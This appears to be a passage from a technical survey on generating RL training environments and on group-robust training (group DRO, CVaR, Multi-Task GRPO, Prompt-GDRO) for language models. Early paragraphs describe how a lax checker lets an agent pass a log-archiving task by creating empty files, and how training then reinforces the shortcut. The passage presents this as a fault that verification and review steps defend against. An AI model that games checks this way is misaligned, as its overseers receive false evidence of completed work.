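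If a task is impossible or its checker rejects correct answers, the student's success rate is zero. A generator with a target success rate drops the task, but an adversary that minimises return is rewarded for generating it. A designer that bases new tasks on the student's failures may repeat the fault. If the checker accepts every answer, the success rate is 1, and RLVE would keep raising the difficulty although the model had learned nothing.

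Faults that produce an intermediate success rate may be the most harmful. Suppose the checker for the log-file task only checks for the right file names in the archive folder. An agent can pass by creating empty files with those names. If it tries this half the time and fails otherwise, the task appears to have ideal difficulty. GRPO then reinforces the shortcut, and the generator gets rewarded for writing similar tasks.

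Zeng and colleagues tried having advanced language models write RLVE's environments but went back to writing them by hand. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, reliable problem generators, and checkers that could handle varied answers. They also rarely used problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as integration, where a checker can differentiate the answer to verify it.

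EvoEnv tests each candidate environment before using it for training. The program has to run, give the same problem when the random seed is the same, and give different problems with different seeds. Its checker must accept the reference answer and reject altered or malformed ones. The model then reviews the code three times, looking for errors such as a leaked answer, and a single objection keeps the environment out of training. The review doesn't affect the model's reward for writing environments, so training doesn't directly reward the model for writing code that fools the reviewer.

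As a final test, the model attempts eight problems from the environment. The environment enters training only if the model solves some of them and fails others. This test excludes many impossible environments, but also many hard ones. If the model's true success rate is 5%, it fails all eight attempts 66% of the time.

GRADUS tries to repair such tasks. When the reference solution and a demonstration lead to different results, a language model diagnoses whether the task or the demonstration is at fault, and the system revises the faulty part. Medium and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted in the first round and 83% of those recovered in the third, so discarding every task that failed its first check would have made the training set easier. In telecom, a student model's success rate rose from 38% before training to 65% when it trained on tasks without any of these checks and repairs,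 and to 75% when it trained on tasks from the full process.

Automatic checks still miss some faults. Ping and colleagues also used GRADUS to write difficult exams, keeping verified tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at most five of eight attempts. Two people reviewed these tasks and judged 87.5% of the airline tasks, all of the retail tasks and 90.5% of the in-car tasks correct. Selecting tasks that a strong model often fails probably increases the share of faulty ones, so these figures may not apply to the training tasks.

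The same concern applies to environment evolution. With larger edits, three advanced models' success rates fell to zero in later generations. The reference solution still passed, but that doesn't show that the instruction mentions everything the checker requires. Fan and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in existing public environments. They kept only 127 of 47,678 environments as starting tasks, although many of the rest may have been sound but too easy. Human reviewers helped them improve the quality checks during development.

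### New kinds of task or harder versions of old ones

A model can improve on a benchmark because it has learned a general skill or because the benchmark resembles its training tasks. The evaluations in this section differ in how closely their benchmarks resemble the training tasks.

| System | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE | Up to 256 kinds of reasoning problem | 50 other kinds of reasoning problem |
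| EvoEnv | Problems written by the model | 50 kinds of problem from RLVE, and public benchmarks |
| LLM-as-Environment-Engineer | Path puzzles with two agents | The same puzzle with three to five agents |
| Environment evolution | Command-line tasks | Other command-line tasks |
| GRADUS | Customer-service and in-car tasks | Other tasks with the same rules and tools |
| COvolve | Mazes and driving in one town | Simpler mazes and a second town |

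RLVE provides the clearest evidence of transfer to new kinds of task. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on the same 50 held-out environments. Every model did better as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit must have come from the variety of tasks. The test environments came from the same collection as the training environments, but gains on public benchmarks suggest the skills were also useful outside it.

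EvoEnv also improved results on public science and programming benchmarks, although it trained only on problems from its own environments and the ten it started with. By contrast, LLM-as-Environment-Engineer tested only on harder versions of its training puzzle. GRADUS kept its test tasks out of training, but a student that has learned one airline's refund rules may not be able to apply another's.

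Fan and colleagues tested environment evolution on new tasks, but they used the same harness, Claude Code, for both training and testing. *CoTrace* reports that gains from training a model's parameters sometimes fail to carry over to another harness, so the improvement on Terminal-Bench might be smaller with a different harness.

The headline results are also averages over each test set, so they could conceal tasks on which a model is still weak.

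## How does group-robust training work?

In group-robust training, the adversary only reweights predefined groups of training data and doesn't build levels. It gives more weight to the group on which the model currently does worst.

Most of the theory and evidence comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts labels and the loss measures its errors. In reinforcement learning, the negative of the return can replace the loss.

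### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) assumes that the training data is a mixture of *m* groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group *g* of a model with parameters θ. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q \in \Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

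Here *q* is a list of *m* nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and $\Delta_m$ is the set of all such lists.

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, no choice of weights gives more than 0.9, and putting all the weight on the third group gives exactly 0.9. The inner maximum is therefore always the loss of the worst group, and the objective is the same as

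$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Each list *q* also describes a mix of groups that the model could meet in deployment. A model with a worst-group loss of 0.4 has an average loss of at most 0.4 under any of these mixes, even without being given each example's group. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. If a developer grouped the cheese mazes into "cheese in the corner" and "cheese elsewhere", group DRO would protect against a change in the groups' proportions, but not against a shift within the second group towards positions that the mouse handles badly.

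### One round of training

Training uses the weighted form because the weights can change gradually. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, the weights start out equal, and each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks a group at random, with equal probability, and draws an example from it.
2. It computes the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η<sub>q</sub>ℓ), where η<sub>q</sub> is a step size.
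3. It rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. It takes a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The effect is easiest to see if all three groups in the example update at once, with a step size of 1.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
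| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.46 | 0.46 |

The three exponentials add up to 5.33, and dividing each by this total gives the new weights. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the third group's weight would reach 98%. In practice, the extra weight should lower that group's loss until another group has the highest loss.

An earlier algorithm by Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, 2019) immediately shifted training weight to the groups with the highest average loss so far. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their later version, which shifts the weight gradually, added less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

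They also prove that, for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over *T* rounds and the best possible worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, improve the bound by a factor of at least √*m*, up to a constant. Their algorithm samples groups in proportion to their current weights, so it draws more often from groups on which the model does worse. It divides each loss by the group's weight before updating, to compensate for sampling the other groups less often. They prove that no algorithm can beat a close variant of theirs by more than a constant factor.

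Some methods need a sample from every group in each round, while others use a single sample per round and so need many rounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues) presents a method that can use any number in between, with about the same total number of samples for a given accuracy. These guarantees all assume convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks.

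### In what sense group DRO regularises training

Regularisation is a change to training meant to improve performance on new data, even if the model then fits the training data less closely. Weight decay, a common form, adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for large parameters and does not use group information.

Group DRO also amounts to adding a penalty to the average loss $\bar{L}$:

$$\max_g L_g(\theta) = \bar{L}(\theta) + \left(\max_g L_g(\theta) - \bar{L}(\theta)\right)$$

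The penalty is the gap between the worst group and the average, so it discourages a model from doing well on average by neglecting one group.

The connection is closer in a milder version from Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*. They let the adversary move only a limited distance ρ away from the groups' training shares $p_g$, where the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g p_g (q_g/p_g - 1)^2$. As long as the limit is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss works out to

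$$\bar{L}(\theta) + \sqrt{2\rho\,\text{Var}_g\!\left(L_g(\theta)\right)}$$

where the average and the variance both use the training shares. The penalty is now proportional to the standard deviation of the loss across groups.

Group DRO only changes how a network balances the groups' losses against each other. Unlike weight decay, it doesn't limit what the network can fit. This matters for large networks, which can often fit every training example. Once every group's training loss is zero, the group DRO penalty is also zero, and the model is optimal under both the average and the worst-group objective, but it may still do badly on new examples from a small group.

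### Why large networks need both kinds

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually gives the right answer:

- Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
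- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the smallest group has sentences that contain such a word but do follow, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two and BERT, a language model, on the third. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

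| Regularisation | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

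With standard settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, so group DRO had almost no training error left to correct. It made little or no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI but helped on Waterbirds.

Strong weight decay was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one pass through the images, instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. Under either restriction, the networks could no longer fit all the training data, and which errors remained depended on the training objective. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% for ordinary training and 97.5% for group DRO.

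Group DRO needed regularisation to work well, but regularisation made ordinary training worse for the worst group on both image datasets. The right kind of regularisation depends on the model, since early stopping helped BERT but strong weight decay did not. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points, which is small compared with the gains for the worst group.

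Small groups still overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and strong weight decay, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000, so training pushes the smaller group's loss lower. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

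A simpler method is to sample every group equally often from the start. After tuning, this achieved a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling corrects for differences in group size, but not for differences in how hard the groups are to learn.

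If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem itself. Such weights may not exist for non-convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, while group DRO achieves 0.6.

Tuning was easier than usual in the Waterbirds experiment because the validation set used to choose settings showed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. A developer with only a handful of validation examples from the rare group would have a much noisier estimate of performance on that group. A simulator that can generate new levels for every group reduces this problem, but a fixed pool of prompts for a language model doesn't.

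### Averaging over the worst fraction

Group DRO can let a single group dominate training. Soma and colleagues point out that a few outlier groups can make the objective useless, for example when an automatic method created the groups. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a milder objective that limits how much weight any group can receive. If no weight can exceed 1/*k*, the adversary does best by spreading its weight evenly over the *k* groups with the highest losses:

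$$\max_{q \in \Delta_m,\ q_g \le 1/k}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_{(i)}(\theta)$$

where $L_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th highest group loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the objective is 0.9 for *k* = 1, 0.7 for *k* = 2 and about 0.53 for *k* = 3. These are the worst-group loss, the average of the worst two thirds, and the ordinary average over groups.

CVaR can also treat every training example as its own group. Oren and colleagues argue that this is too cautious for language, because the sentences with the highest loss may be ungrammatical, so they apply CVaR to topics instead. No topic's weight can exceed 1/α times its share of the training data, so at α = 0.2 a topic with a 10% share can get at most half of the total weight.

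CVaR still ignores every group outside the worst fraction. Zhou and colleagues compare a model with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs with a model that has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Most developers would want the first model, but group DRO selects the second because its highest loss is 1.0 rather than 1.1. CVaR over the worst two pairs selects the first, whose average loss on those pairs is 0.6 rather than 1.0, but it ignores the remaining pair. Zhou and colleagues' own objective takes all three pairs into account. With ρ = 0.1, the first model scores 0.64 (an average loss of 0.43 plus a penalty of 0.21) and the second scores 1.0.

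### When the agent does not know its task group

In reinforcement learning, the agent may have to work out which kind of task it faces while performing it. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) models this as a group distributionally robust Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the environment selects a group and then a task from that group, and the agent observes neither. In one example from the paper, a simulated half-cheetah has a failed joint. The group is determined by which joint failed, and tasks in the same group differ in the mass of the torso.

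The agent keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for each group. It starts with equal probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule during the episode, and chooses actions based on the belief and the current state. Because the belief may be wrong, the agent plans for the worst belief within a distance ξ of its own. For a single belief, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat{b} \in \mathcal{C}_{\xi}(b)}\ \sum_z \hat{b}(z) \sum_m \mu_z(m)\, U_m(\pi)$$

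Here $\mathcal{C}_{\xi}(b)$ is the set of nearby beliefs, $\mu_z(m)$ is the probability of task $m$ within group $z$, and $U_m(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return on that task. In the full process, the adversary can choose a new belief at every step. This objective protects against the agent's mistakes about which group it is in, unlike group DRO, which protects against changes in how common each group is.

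Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two actions. The safe action always earns 5. The risky action earns 22 in task 0 and nothing in task 1. Group 0 contains task 0 with 80% probability and task 1 otherwise, while group 1 contains only task 1. The agent thinks that both groups are equally likely, and ξ is 0.2. The best choice depends on what the adversary can change:

- An adversary that changes the belief about groups can lower the probability of group 0 from 0.5 to 0.3. The risky action is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 22 = 5.28, so the agent takes it.
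- An adversary that changes the belief about individual tasks can lower the probability of task 0 from 0.4 to 0.2. The risky action is then worth 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, so the agent plays safe.
- An adversary that can pick any group picks group 1, where the risky action earns nothing, and the agent again plays safe.

For the same ξ, the worst-case return is provably never lower when the adversary changes the belief about groups than in the other two cases. The agent is less cautious only because this adversary is weaker. If the true probability of task 0 were 0.2, the risky action would earn 4.4 on average, less than the safe action. The method therefore relies on knowing the mix of tasks within each group.

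### Experiments with uncertain groups

Xu and colleagues trained agents in three environments, with five runs per method.

| Environment | What defines the group | What varies within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Side engines normal or swapped | Engine power |
| Half-cheetah | Which of six joints has failed | Torso mass |
| Football, three attackers against two defenders | Types of player | Skill of the players |

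During training, the algorithm altered the agent's beliefs about task groups to lower its predicted return, and trained the agent to do well despite the change. One baseline altered beliefs about individual tasks, and another altered the observed state. Agents trained with altered group beliefs reached a higher final return than both baselines in all three environments. Altering beliefs about individual tasks made training unstable in the lunar lander and half-cheetah environments, and agents trained with altered states failed to learn in any of them.

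Another test added errors to the agents' beliefs after training. In football and on the half-cheetah, the group-based agents consistently withstood these errors better than the baselines, including agents trained with the correct group labels. The lunar lander results varied widely between runs, and there the group-based agents did better than agents trained with correct labels only when the errors were frequent.

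The size of the permitted change, ξ, needs tuning. On the half-cheetah, robustness improved as ξ rose to 0.2, but values of 0.25 or more tended to make training unstable.

In these experiments, the researchers generated the agents' beliefs about their group by adding random errors to the true group, rather than having the agents infer it from what they observed. This let the researchers control the error rate. The results are good evidence that the agents tolerate random errors. An agent that infers its own group is more likely to make systematic errors, for instance if failures in two different joints make the half-cheetah move in a similar way, and the experiments don't show how well the method works with those.

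### Who defines the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A developer who hasn't noticed that the cheese is usually in the corner has no reason to group mazes by the position of the cheese. If the developer groups them by number of walls instead, the cheese will usually be in the corner in every group. A mouse that runs to the corner will have a low average loss in all of them, so no choice of group weights will reveal the problem.

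The groups don't have to be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the developer still needs some idea of which attribute matters.

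Another option is to infer groups from the data. Oren and colleagues used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, and assigned each sentence to its most likely topic. They trained a language model on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news, then tested it on reviews alone. With ordinary training, its perplexity was 43 (lower means better predictions). A model trained only on reviews achieved 32. Topic CVaR lowered the mixed-data model's perplexity by 5.5 points, half of that gap. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

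Soma and colleagues mention a method that forms groups from the mistakes models make during training. It could reveal weaknesses that nobody anticipated, but it often produces many groups, which slows worst-group training.

### Groups that are simply hard

A group's loss can be high because the model has learned little about that group, or because no model could do much better on it. Group DRO treats both cases alike. Suppose the three groups from the earlier example have the following lowest achievable losses.

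| Group | Current loss | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Group DRO puts the most weight on group 3, even though training can lower that group's loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.4 for group 2. When Oren and colleagues applied CVaR to raw losses, training likewise focused almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

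Noisy labels and missing information are two reasons why groups differ in this way. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers two groups from the same population, where one group's records include every test in the other's and some additional ones. The lowest achievable loss for the group with more tests is no higher than the other group's, provided that its model can ignore the extra tests.

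Minimax excess risk subtracts the lowest achievable loss before comparing groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left[L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')\right]$$

Minimax excess risk optimization is minimax regret with groups in place of levels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, credit the proposal to Agarwal and Zhang (2022). Subtracting each group's lowest achievable risk matters only because the adversary can change the groups' weights. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) notes that for a fixed mix of groups, the same parameters minimise both the excess risk and the ordinary risk.

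The lowest achievable loss on each group has to be estimated. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes Agarwal and Zhang's procedure, which trains a separate model on each group, subtracts that model's loss from the group's loss, and then runs group DRO on the differences. Zhang and colleagues developed a more efficient method for convex losses and showed that errors in these estimates have only a limited effect on it. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) gives another algorithm for smooth and strongly convex losses, so its analysis doesn't cover neural networks either.

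Oren and colleagues had already used a version of this idea that took little compute in 2019. They estimated each topic's difficulty with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Errors in these estimates don't matter if they are the same for every topic, because the ranking stays unchanged. But if the bigram model is unusually poor on one topic, that topic appears harder than it is and receives too little weight. PAIRED underestimates regret for the same reason when its antagonist plays a level badly.

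If a network is large enough to fit every group's training data perfectly, the lowest training loss is zero for every group, so subtracting it changes nothing. The lowest loss would then have to be estimated from data held out of training, and small groups have little data to hold out.

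## What does worst-group training do for language models?

Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. In supervised learning a high loss means poor predictions, but the GRPO loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it is a poor measure of how well a model does on a task. A prompt also contributes no gradient when all its sampled answers get the same reward, however much weight its group has. Two methods from 2026 adapt worst-group training to GRPO. Multi-Task GRPO weights tasks the developer has named, while Prompt-GDRO groups prompts by how often the model currently solves them.

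### Limiting the gap between tasks

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, consider *K* tasks, each with its own prompts and its own automatic checker. Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the model's expected reward on task *k*, minus an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model. The aim is to maximise the average reward while keeping the gap between any two tasks within a limit ε:

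$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_k(\theta) - J_j(\theta)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } j, k$$

To make this tractable, they replace the limit with a game in which an adversary chooses task weights *z*:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{z \in \Delta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k J_k(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|z_k - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

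The last term penalises the adversary for departing from equal weights. Shifting weight from a task to the worst one benefits the adversary only if their rewards differ by more than ε. Suppose three tasks have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. With ε = 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the third task. With ε = 0.2, it moves only the first task's weight to the third, which gives weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If ε exceeds 0.5, the weights stay equal and training maximises the unweighted average reward.

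### Why strict worst-task weighting collapsed

Ramesh and colleagues first tried ε = 0. They computed the weights from a list of scores ξ as $z = \text{softmax}(\xi)$, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. After each policy update, they changed the scores by

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\Big(J_k - \sum_j z_j J_j\Big)$$

where β is a step size. A task whose reward is below the weighted average gains weight.

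In a test with three tasks, the worst task's weight quickly approached 1 and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that the model learned easily, got almost no weight for most of the run. Average accuracy and the worst task's accuracy both ended up low.

The collapse follows from the objective, because the adversary's best response when ε = 0 is to put all its weight on the worst task. A hard reasoning task can remain the worst for many updates, and as its score steadily rises, the exponential weighting gives it nearly all of the weight.

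A simple remedy is to pull the scores back towards zero at every step. With three tasks, a strong pull matched the worst-task accuracy of the method Ramesh and colleagues eventually adopted and had higher average accuracy. With nine tasks, the same pull gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO, which discards prompts with no gradient. A weaker pull beat DAPO but not the adopted method.

### Weighting by reward and improvement

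Multi-Task GRPO also takes into account whether a task is still improving. It replaces the reward in the weight update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective produced by the latest policy update, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

The rule comes from a game over a single update. The policy chooses a direction *d* in which to change its parameters, and the adversary chooses the weights:

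$$\max_{d}\ \min_{z \in \Delta_K}\ \sum_k z_k \langle \nabla J_{\text{GRPO},k},\, d\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k J_k$$

The best direction $d$ is the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients. The slope of the adversary's objective with respect to $z_k$ is then $\langle \nabla J_{\text{GRPO},k}, d\rangle + \lambda J_k$. For a small update, the first term is proportional to the improvement on task *k*, so the algorithm can measure that improvement instead of computing a separate gradient for every task.

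In the invented example below, the three tasks start with equal weights, and the step size is 10 to make the changes easy to see.

| Task | Reward | Improvement | New weight, λ = 0.2 | New weight, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

B and C have the same reward, but C gains more weight because it has stalled. At the smaller λ, B loses weight because it is improving without extra weight. At the larger λ, low reward matters more, so both weak tasks gain weight.

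### Making the weights survive filtering

These weights have the intended effect only if each task's share of the prompts that produce a gradient matches its weight. Suppose two equally weighted tasks each contribute 100 prompts, but 80 of the first task's prompts and 20 of the second's produce no gradient. The first task then supplies only 20 of the 100 remaining prompts, or a fifth of the training signal.

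Multi-Task GRPO corrects this with a ratio-preserving sampler:

1. It draws a target number of usable prompts for each task, based on the weights.
2. It multiplies each task's sampling rate by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a maximum of 5, where ρ is the share of that task's prompts that recently produced no gradient.
3. It samples three times as many prompts as the batch needs, generates answers, and discards prompts with no gradient.
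4. If a task is still short of its target, it samples again, favouring the tasks with the largest shortfalls.
5. It stops when every target is met or after a fixed number of rounds, then fills any remaining places with spare prompts from other tasks.

In the example, the multipliers are 5 and 1.25, so 200 prompts split into 160 and 40. About 32 usable prompts remain from each task.

### Three experiments on named tasks

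Ramesh and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B on medium-difficulty versions of three puzzles. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Zebra is a logic puzzle about matching people with their properties, and in ARC the model must find the rule behind three examples. In a second experiment, they used easy, medium and hard versions of all three puzzles as nine tasks. In a third, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, ARC, and questions in chemistry and physics.

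The baselines were GRPO and DAPO with equal sampling, and versions of both that favoured tasks with larger absolute advantages. The table gives accuracy on each method's worst task.

| Experiment | GRPO | DAPO | Multi-Task GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, 3B model | 30.3% | 52.6% | 58.8% (λ = 0.25) |
| Nine tasks, 3B model | about 30% | about 40% | 46.3% (λ = 1.2) |
| Mixed subjects, 7B model | 15.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% (λ = 0.2) |

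The table uses the best λ in each experiment, which slightly favours Multi-Task GRPO. With three tasks, its average accuracy was no lower than the baselines'. With nine tasks, raising λ raised accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average. At small values of λ, the model did worse than DAPO on easy puzzles and better on hard ones. The 7B model showed the same trade-off, and its worst-task accuracy was 33.1% at λ = 0.05. The useful range of λ differed between experiments, so a developer would have to tune λ for each new mixture of tasks.

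Training on the puzzle families one after another did worse than training on them together. The best sequential run reached 41.1% on its worst task, because the model partly forgot earlier puzzles. With three tasks, Multi-Task GRPO brought every task to 50% in 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO, even though each step took about 10% longer.

Testing the components separately on three tasks shows where the gains came from.

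| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| Both parts, λ = 0.25 | 58.8% | no lower than DAPO |

Adaptive weights alone nearly equalised performance across the tasks, but partly by making the model worse at the easy one. The average was 43.9%, so no task can have exceeded 48%. ARC received about 80% of the weight but only 45% of the usable prompts. With equal weights, and therefore no adversary, the sampler produced about 24 of the 28.5 points by which the full method beat GRPO. Worst-task weighting added the last four points, or about eight of the 200 test questions. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for discarding prompts with no gradient than for using an adversary.

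### Prompt-GDRO: groups based on success rate

Panaganti and colleagues group prompts without using task names. For each prompt, they track how often at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, a measure called pass@8. They sort prompts by this rate into ten groups, from below 10% to above 90%. A prompt changes groups only when its estimated pass@8 crosses a boundary by some margin, so random variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth.

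Prompt-GDRO keeps a running score for each group *b*, where $\bar{\ell}_t(b)$ is the average loss of that group's prompts at step *t*:

$$S_t(b) = (1-\beta)\,S_{t-1}(b) + \beta\,\bar{\ell}_t(b), \qquad \omega_t(b) = \exp\left(\eta\, S_t(b)\right)$$

The algorithm limits extreme scores, then multiplies the advantage of every answer in the group by the weight ω, which is at most 15. It does not change the mix of sampled prompts. The experiments used β = 0.12 and η = 0.65.

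If the groups were fixed and the scores equalled their true losses $L_b$, these weights would approximately minimise a smooth version of the worst-group loss:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b(\theta)}$$

This quantity is never below the worst-group loss and exceeds it by at most (log *B*)/η. With ten groups and η = 0.65, the excess can be as large as 3.5, which is more than the full range of rewards in these experiments (−1 to 1). A group whose score is higher by 1 gets only about 1.9 times the weight, so the preference for higher-scoring groups is mild compared with strict worst-group training.

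The groups also change during training, because a prompt moves to a higher group when the model learns to solve it. The algorithm defines the lowest group as prompts with an estimated pass@8 below about 10%, so training can empty that group but can't raise its success rate much. A topic isn't tied to a fixed group, so Prompt-GDRO, unlike ordinary group DRO, offers no guarantee if the mix of topics changes.

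### Does the GRPO loss reveal the worst group?

Ramesh and colleagues don't use the GRPO loss to measure performance on a task because it can be zero whether the model gets every answer wrong or every answer right.

The problem also affects prompts between these two extremes. GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the objective for a prompt, apart from any penalty, is the average advantage. That average is always zero because GRPO subtracts the mean reward. The loss therefore starts at the same value whether the model never, sometimes or always solves the prompt.

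Prompt-GDRO's loss for a prompt is the negative of this objective plus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{J}^{\text{CLIP}}_j(\theta) + \beta_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term starts at zero for every prompt and changes only as the model trains further on the same answers. The penalty has a coefficient of 0.001, and neither term measures how often the model succeeds. The objection therefore applies to Prompt-GDRO's score as defined in the published equations. Sorting prompts by success rate keeps failed and mastered prompts in separate groups, but each group's weight still depends on the ambiguous loss.

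In the experiments, however, the weights were far from equal and leaned towards prompts that the model could already partly solve. Panaganti and colleagues interpret this as the adversary finding the frontier of what the model can learn. A simpler explanation may be that the weights favoured rare groups. Their settings also divide each group's loss by its share of the batch, which gives the rarest groups the highest scores if losses are positive and similar across groups. Partly solved prompts are rare early in training. Later in the 8B model's run, unsolved prompts became rare, and the weights shifted slightly towards them. The main experiments don't separate the two explanations.

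A faulty score does no harm on prompts where every sampled answer is wrong, because these prompts produce no gradient at any weight. The harm is on prompts that the model solves only very occasionally. For a prompt with a pass@8 of 10%, the four answers sampled in training include a correct one about 5% of the time. Extra weight on those few successes could help, but the loss does not clearly push the adversary to assign it.

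Multi-Task GRPO still has part of this problem, because its improvement term is also a change in the GRPO objective, which is close to zero for both mastered and hopeless tasks. The reward term distinguishes the two, so the hopeless task correctly gains weight. But the sampler then can't find usable prompts for it and fills the batch with other tasks.

### Rollout-GDRO: moving sampling effort

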